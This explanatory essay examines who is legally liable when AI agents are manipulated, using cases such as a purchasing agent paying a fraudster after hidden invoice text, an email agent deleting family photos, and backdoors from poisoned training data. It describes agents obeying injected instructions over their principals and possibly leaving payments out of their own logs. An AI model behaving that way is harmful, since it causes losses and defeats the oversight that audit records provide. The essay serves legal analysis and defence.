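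That kind of attack was foreseeable. Binance had stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea that year, and it had known since June that somebody had compromised one of its wallet team's computers. Whether it was negligent depends on what it did with this knowledge, and especially on what the AI tool could do for someone who controlled one engineer's computer.

Without waiting for that to be settled, Binance apologised, said that the theft "should not have happened" and promised to cover all customer losses, although by 3 November only about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted. Even if their losses are covered, customers can still ask what the AI tool had access to, who gave it that access, and why nobody stopped the attackers in the nine days between their use of the tool and the theft.

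## Who is liable in law for what a manipulated AI agent does?

Binance promised to cover its customers' losses without waiting for a court. If the software company refuses to repay the €40,000, the firm can sue, and the court can decide who pays without ruling on whether the purchasing agent was to blame. An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or put it on trial. The court considers what the people and companies involved did, and sometimes only what they sold or promised.

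### Crimes through an innocent agent

In criminal law, a person who commits a crime through someone blameless, known as an innocent agent, counts as having committed it himself. In an English case from 1840, Catharine Michael, who wanted to kill her baby, gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was guilty of murder, although she had never asked the boy to do anything.

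The doctrine is about people and doesn't strictly cover software, but the fraudster is liable either way. If the purchasing agent is a tool, he stole the money himself, just as a bomber who uses a timer is a murderer without any special doctrine. If the agent were a person with a full excuse, the doctrine would make the fraudster the thief. Under a US federal statute, the choice between the two doesn't matter. Anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if he or another did it directly is punishable as if he had done it, and the wording doesn't mention the kind of intermediary.

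The choice would matter if the intermediary were partly guilty. A human clerk who suspects that the account is false and pays anyway is not an innocent agent, so a prosecutor might have to charge the fraudster as her accomplice. Software cannot be guilty of a crime, so this difficulty does not arise. Whether the agent in version C missed an obvious warning greatly affects its moral excuse, but not the charge against the fraudster.

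Fraud traditionally meant deceiving a person, and perhaps no human read the invoice. Legislators dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a false statement counts even if the fraudster submits it to a device that responds without human involvement. Germany created a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986, which covers people who enrich themselves by feeding false data into a computer process. Hidden text with false bank details fits both laws quite well, and neither requires a court to decide whether a machine can be deceived.

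Hacking laws fit AI agents less well. The law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, is poorly equipped for harm by AI agents because it requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that nobody is quite sure who is liable when an agent breaks into a company and no human told it to. This problem is smaller when someone has manipulated the agent, because that person usually had the intention that the developer and the user lacked. But the agent may go beyond the manipulator's plan. If the fraudster only wanted a payment and the agent broke into the supplier's computer to arrange it, a prosecutor might struggle to show that anyone intended the break-in.

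### When a later crime breaks the chain

A conviction does not return the money if the fraudster has spent it, and he is unlikely to be convicted if nobody can find him. The firm will therefore seek compensation from the software company, which will probably reply that a criminal caused the loss. In negligence law, this argument relies on an intervening cause, an event between the careless act and the harm that is significant enough to end the careless person's liability. A stranger's deliberate crime is a standard example.

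A third party's deliberate wrongdoing often does not release from liability someone whose carelessness made it possible. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief came in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay because theft was exactly what he should have guarded against by locking the door. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), by contrast, teenagers broke into an empty cinema in Scotland and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The owners were not liable because they did not know that trespassers had been lighting fires there and had no particular reason to expect it.

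The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, has a rule that explains the first result. If someone's conduct is careless at least partly because a third person might do a certain thing, the careless person remains liable when the third person does it, even if it is a crime.

The software company that let its agent send any sum to any new account is in the same position as the decorator. Payment fraud is the main reason for having a limit, so the fraud does not break the chain of causation between the missing limit and the loss.

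The answer would be different if the company had been careless about something else. Suppose a careless update delays all payments by a day, and the fraudster's invoice arrives in the meantime. Without the delay, the agent would have paid the real invoice first and rejected the forgery as a duplicate. The delay helped to cause the loss, but theft is not one of the risks that made the update careless, so the company has a good argument that the fraudster's crime breaks the chain of causation.

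The argument about intervening cause matters only once someone has shown that the defendant was careless, so a developer that took proper care with its training data does not need it.

In many legal systems, negligence law also gives little protection against purely financial loss unless the parties had a contract or some other special relationship. The firm has a contract with the software company but probably none with the developer, so its claim against the developer is much weaker, even if the developer was more careless.

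### A security flaw as a product defect

Product liability does not require the victim to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026. As corrected in May 2026, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to products placed on the market or put into service before then.

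It would not help the firm recover its €40,000, because it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so an individual whose agent paid a fraudster could not rely on it either.

Suppose instead that a family pays for a household agent that sorts its email and files. Hidden text in an email makes the agent delete the only copies of twenty years of photographs. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers this kind of loss. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, it makes no difference whether the family installed the software or used it online, and a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

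The family has to show that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, a court must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, among other things. The recitals add that a security vulnerability can make a product defective, and that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

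A manufacturer might reasonably argue that nobody is entitled to expect a language model that hidden text cannot mislead, since every current model can be misled to some degree. But the family bought a whole product, not just a model, and the public might well expect an agent that reads strangers' emails to keep deleted files for a month, or to ask before it empties a folder. A warning in the manual that the agent may obey hidden instructions would not be enough, because under the recitals a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing its possible dangers.

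Under Article 13, a third party's act, such as the criminal's email, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when that act and a defect in the agent together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. But the victim's own fault can reduce that liability, for instance if the family negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the deletion.

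One of the manufacturer's defences is to prove that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but this will rarely help with manipulation. The email in this example exploited a weakness that already existed, and a backdoor from poisoned training data was already in the model when the family bought it. The defence also fails if a later defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control or from a lack of necessary security updates.

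A second defence applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. It is hard to use for prompt injection, which researchers have studied for years, because it does not cover a known weakness that nobody can repair. It suits version A better, but the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a developer that never tested for backdoors cannot succeed by saying it did not know how.

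If the company that built the household agent bought its model from a developer and the model was defective, the family can claim from both. A company that substantially modifies a model outside its developer's control and then sells it also counts as a manufacturer. Fine-tuning might therefore make a deployer liable as a manufacturer, depending on how much it changes the model's purpose or risks.

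### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly approved the final version of the bill, AB 316, by 78 votes to none and that it became law in October 2025. The section took effect on 1 January 2026.

Someone who causes harm can sometimes escape liability by pointing to an independent cause. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators worried that developers and users would call an AI's own decision an independent cause, for example after an AI system misdiagnosed a patient.

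PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises the rule as a ban on arguing that the AI itself caused the harm, but the wording is narrower and covers only the argument that the AI acted autonomously. A company that says "a fraudster made our agent pay" is arguing nearly the opposite, that someone else caused the agent to act. The section also expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. The software company can therefore still argue that the fraudster's crime was an intervening cause, and the outcome will depend on whether that kind of crime was foreseeable.

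The section also does not make anyone newly liable. The firm still has to prove its case under ordinary rules, and if the company took every reasonable precaution, it is no worse off for losing a bad excuse.

### A draft bill and a rule for hacked cars

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of the US Congress, would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes the draft in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft is not law and has only one Republican backer.

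The word "unintended" would be ambiguous in cases of manipulation. The developer did not intend the €40,000 payment, but the fraudster did. If the rule covers whatever the developer did not intend, the developer might be liable for a payment that only the software company could have limited. If it covers only what nobody intended, a developer could escape liability by proving that its model was easy to manipulate, which would be a strange reason to excuse it. There would also be a dispute about whether the firm is a third party, since it was using the agent.

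In April 2018, Japan's government adopted a policy outline on automated driving that treats an injury caused by a hacked car like one caused by a stolen car. The owner can be liable if they neglected necessary security. Otherwise, the owner is not liable, and a government scheme compensates the victim, as it does after hit-and-run accidents.

This approach compensates the victim even if everyone but the hacker took proper care, without treating a careful owner as careless. Such a scheme is easier to justify for injured pedestrians than for the firm, though, because a business can buy insurance against payment fraud. The EU directive allows member states to set up comparable schemes for people who cannot get compensation because no liable party can pay.

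### Whose words and whose instructions?

Courts have also begun to decide when a company must answer for what its AI system produces. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making or spreading certain false claims about two publishing companies. The claims appeared in AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with Google's search results. Someone had searched for a publisher's name with the German word for a scam, and the summary linked the publishers to subscription traps and other dubious practices. It had confused them with unrelated companies.

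Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, so it could be liable only after someone told it about an obvious violation. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the court's reasons: the summaries are in the AI's own words, they contained claims that were in none of the sources, and treating them like ordinary search results would leave the victims without a remedy. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, observes that the theory of liability was unusual even though the falsehood was ordinary.

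The court issued an interim injunction, which under German law does not depend on fault, so it did not need to find that the AI or anyone at Google had done anything wrong. It did not award damages, but Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the company has announced that it will appeal.

Four days later, another German court treated the same sort of text very differently. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, reports that the Berlin II regional court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search results. The court held that users understand such text as a summary of other websites and that the search engine only provides the technical framework. The two decisions do not strictly contradict each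 other, because the claims were of different kinds.

Neither case involved manipulation, which would sharpen the difference. Suppose a rival publishes false pages about a publisher so that the AI will repeat them. Under the Berlin court's reasoning, the search company could blame the rival. The Munich court could still say that the summary was in Google's own words, but no longer that its claims appeared in none of the sources. The publisher might also have a remedy against the rival, if it could find them. The Munich ruling therefore gives some support for holding a company liable for the output of a manipulated system, but less than for the output of a system that makes things up.

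*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recalls that Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. Schneier concludes that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as a company has to honour contracts that its human agents sign.

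Even on this comparison, the deployer does not have to honour everything a manipulated agent does. If a fraudster's hidden text causes the purchasing agent to order €40,000 of goods from an honest seller, the seller can often hold the firm to the contract, as long as the seller reasonably believed that the agent had authority. If the fraudster were the seller, he could not enforce the same order, because he would know that the agent had no real authority to place it. The agent is manipulated in the same way in both cases, and only the other party's knowledge differs.

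American courts have considered related claims. PYMNTS reports that one court allowed discrimination claims against the software company Workday to proceed, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. In March 2026, another court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. That case was before an appeal court in June. A manager's permission may therefore not make everything her agent does lawful, even when nobody has manipulated it.

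Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar point to Schneier's at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, we would not ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson also objected to language that makes AI agents sound like people, because he thinks it helps companies avoid liability. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports him as saying that companies had described systems escaping human control, but later reviews of the audit trails showed that those systems were following instructions. These conference remarks do not bind anyone, though the FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

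Ferguson's principle is easy to apply when only one person instructs the agent. In version C, however, the manager told the agent to pay the supplier, and the fraudster told it to use the new account. If responsibility follows the instruction to use that account, it falls on the fraudster, who has disappeared. Hennis argues that a deploying company is responsible for the agent's task, which systems the agent can reach and who approved that access. That is a better guide here, because the company chose how much the agent could do on an unauthorised instruction.

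### Who pays the fraudster's share?

Suppose a court can hold the software company liable and decides that the fraudster's fair share of the loss is €30,000 and the company's is €10,000. Nobody can find the fraudster. Under several-only liability, each party pays only its own share, so the firm recovers €10,000. Under joint and several liability, the firm can recover the whole €40,000 from the software company, which can then claim €30,000 from the fraudster if he is found. The shares are the same under both rules, but the risk that the fraudster never pays falls on the firm under the first and on the software company under the second.

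Liability becomes more complicated if the developer and the firm were also careless. Suppose the court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the fraudster, 20 to the software company, 10 to the developer and 10 to the firm. These percentages are invented and, unlike degrees of moral responsibility, must add up to 100. The table shows who ends up bearing the loss.

| Situation | Fraudster | Software company | Developer | Firm |
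|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster pays his share | €24,000 | €8,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| He has disappeared: several-only liability | €0 | €8,000 | €4,000 | €28,000 |
| He has disappeared: joint and several liability | €0 | €24,000 | €12,000 | €4,000 |
| He has disappeared: everyone else divides his share | €0 | €20,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

In the third row, the firm can claim €36,000 from either the company or the developer. The figures are calculated on the assumption that these two then divide it in proportion to their fault. If the developer is bankrupt, the company pays the whole €36,000. The last row follows the approach of the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law that American lawyers drafted in 1977. This approach divides the missing €24,000 in the ratio 20:10:10, and the firm bears part of it because it was also at fault.

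Several-only liability seems fairer to a company that made a small mistake, since the company does not have to pay a criminal's share of the damages. It also removes much of the company's legal incentive to guard against that kind of crime, even when failing to do so was the company's mistake and the precaution would have been most useful. The American Law Institute accepts this reasoning in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, under which someone who is liable for failing to protect another person from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing is also jointly and severally liable for the wrongdoer's share.

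Jurisdictions differ on whether each defendant can be held liable for the whole loss. The EU directive requires joint and several liability for manufacturers who are liable for the same damage. In California, defendants are liable only for their own share of non-economic harm such as pain and distress, but liability for economic losses such as stolen money usually remains joint. The evidence of other people's fault that section 1714.46 preserves would therefore matter less for a €40,000 loss than for a patient's suffering.

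The contract may limit what the firm can recover, whichever of these rules applies. If it caps the software company's liability at a year's fees, and those fees are €6,000, the firm may recover only €6,000. Burgess thinks that users who accept a provider's terms take on responsibility for using its tools safely. The EU directive prevents manufacturers from using such terms against the people it protects, so the family with the lost photographs could ignore them, but businesses don't have that protection.

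### "It was hacked"

A party facing liability has a reason to say that someone hacked the agent. Even if this is true, how it affects liability depends on the legal claim against that party.

| Claim | Effect of proving that a fraudster manipulated the agent |
|---|---|
| Criminal charge of theft against the manager | A complete defence, unless she was working with him |
| Negligence claim against the software company | A defence only if the attack was unforeseeable or the company took reasonable precautions |
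| Contract claim against the software company | Depends on what the company promised |
| A private person's claim under the EU directive | No reduction if the product was defective, and the attack may help to prove that it was |
| Claim in California | Section 1714.46 allows the argument, and the court considers causation and foreseeability |

A company that says its AI agent was hacked may be giving evidence against itself. A hack would show that the company did not steal the money, but also that an outsider could control its agent.

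A claim of hacking can also be hard to disprove. In 2003, an English jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager whose computer had attacked a server at the port of Houston. He said someone else had taken control of it with a malicious program. Investigators found no trace of one, but he replied that it could have deleted itself. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the mere possibility of a hack can be enough for an acquittal. In a civil case, the party who relies on the hack will usually have to show that it probably happened.

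For version C, the best evidence is the original invoice and a full record of the text that reached the model. An investigator can give the same agent the invoice many times, with and without the hidden text. Suppose the agent pays in 96 of 100 runs with the text and in 3 of 100 without it. If the text never prevents a payment, the probability that it caused this payment is 1 − 3/96, or about 97 per cent. If the agent paid in 30 runs with the text and 20 without it, the probability would be 1 − 20/30, or about 33 per cent. The text would clearly have some influence, but the agent would probably have paid anyway. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the text counts as the cause only if it more than doubles the rate of payment.

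The test is reliable only if the reconstruction uses the same model version, standing instructions and saved notes, and the developer may have replaced the model since. The test also does not show who wrote the text. A dishonest manager could add hidden instructions to a real invoice, send the money to her own account and blame an unknown hacker. Email records and the file's history would be more useful for identifying the writer than anything inside the model.

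With a backdoor, more of the evidence is in the model and less is in the invoice. Finding the trigger does not prove that anyone planted it, since models also learn false shortcuts by accident. Investigators would have to find suspicious documents in the training data and trace them to someone. Saved copies of the model can narrow down when the behaviour appeared. Retraining the model without the documents would provide stronger evidence but could cost far more than €40,000. A cheaper test on a small model may mislead, because the effect of planted data can depend on the data around it.

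Failing to find a backdoor does not prove that there was none, because investigators cannot try every possible trigger phrase. A defendant should not benefit much from this uncertainty. Otherwise any company could answer any claim by suggesting that its model contains a backdoor too well hidden to find.

Whoever runs the agent usually holds most of the evidence, which puts the victim at a disadvantage. Under the EU directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply. The same presumption applies if the product lacks logging that the law requires. If a defect is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the claimant only has to show that one was likely, without explaining how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut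 each presumption. None of this helps the firm recover its €40,000, so it would be wise to demand a contractual right to see the logs.

Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need records that nobody can alter, showing who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. For version C, the records also need to include the exact text of every document the agent read. Otherwise they will show only that the manager authorised a payment and the agent made one. The surrounding software should keep these records, because an agent that writes its own log may follow hidden instructions to leave out a payment, or may honestly record a forged explanation as its reason for paying.
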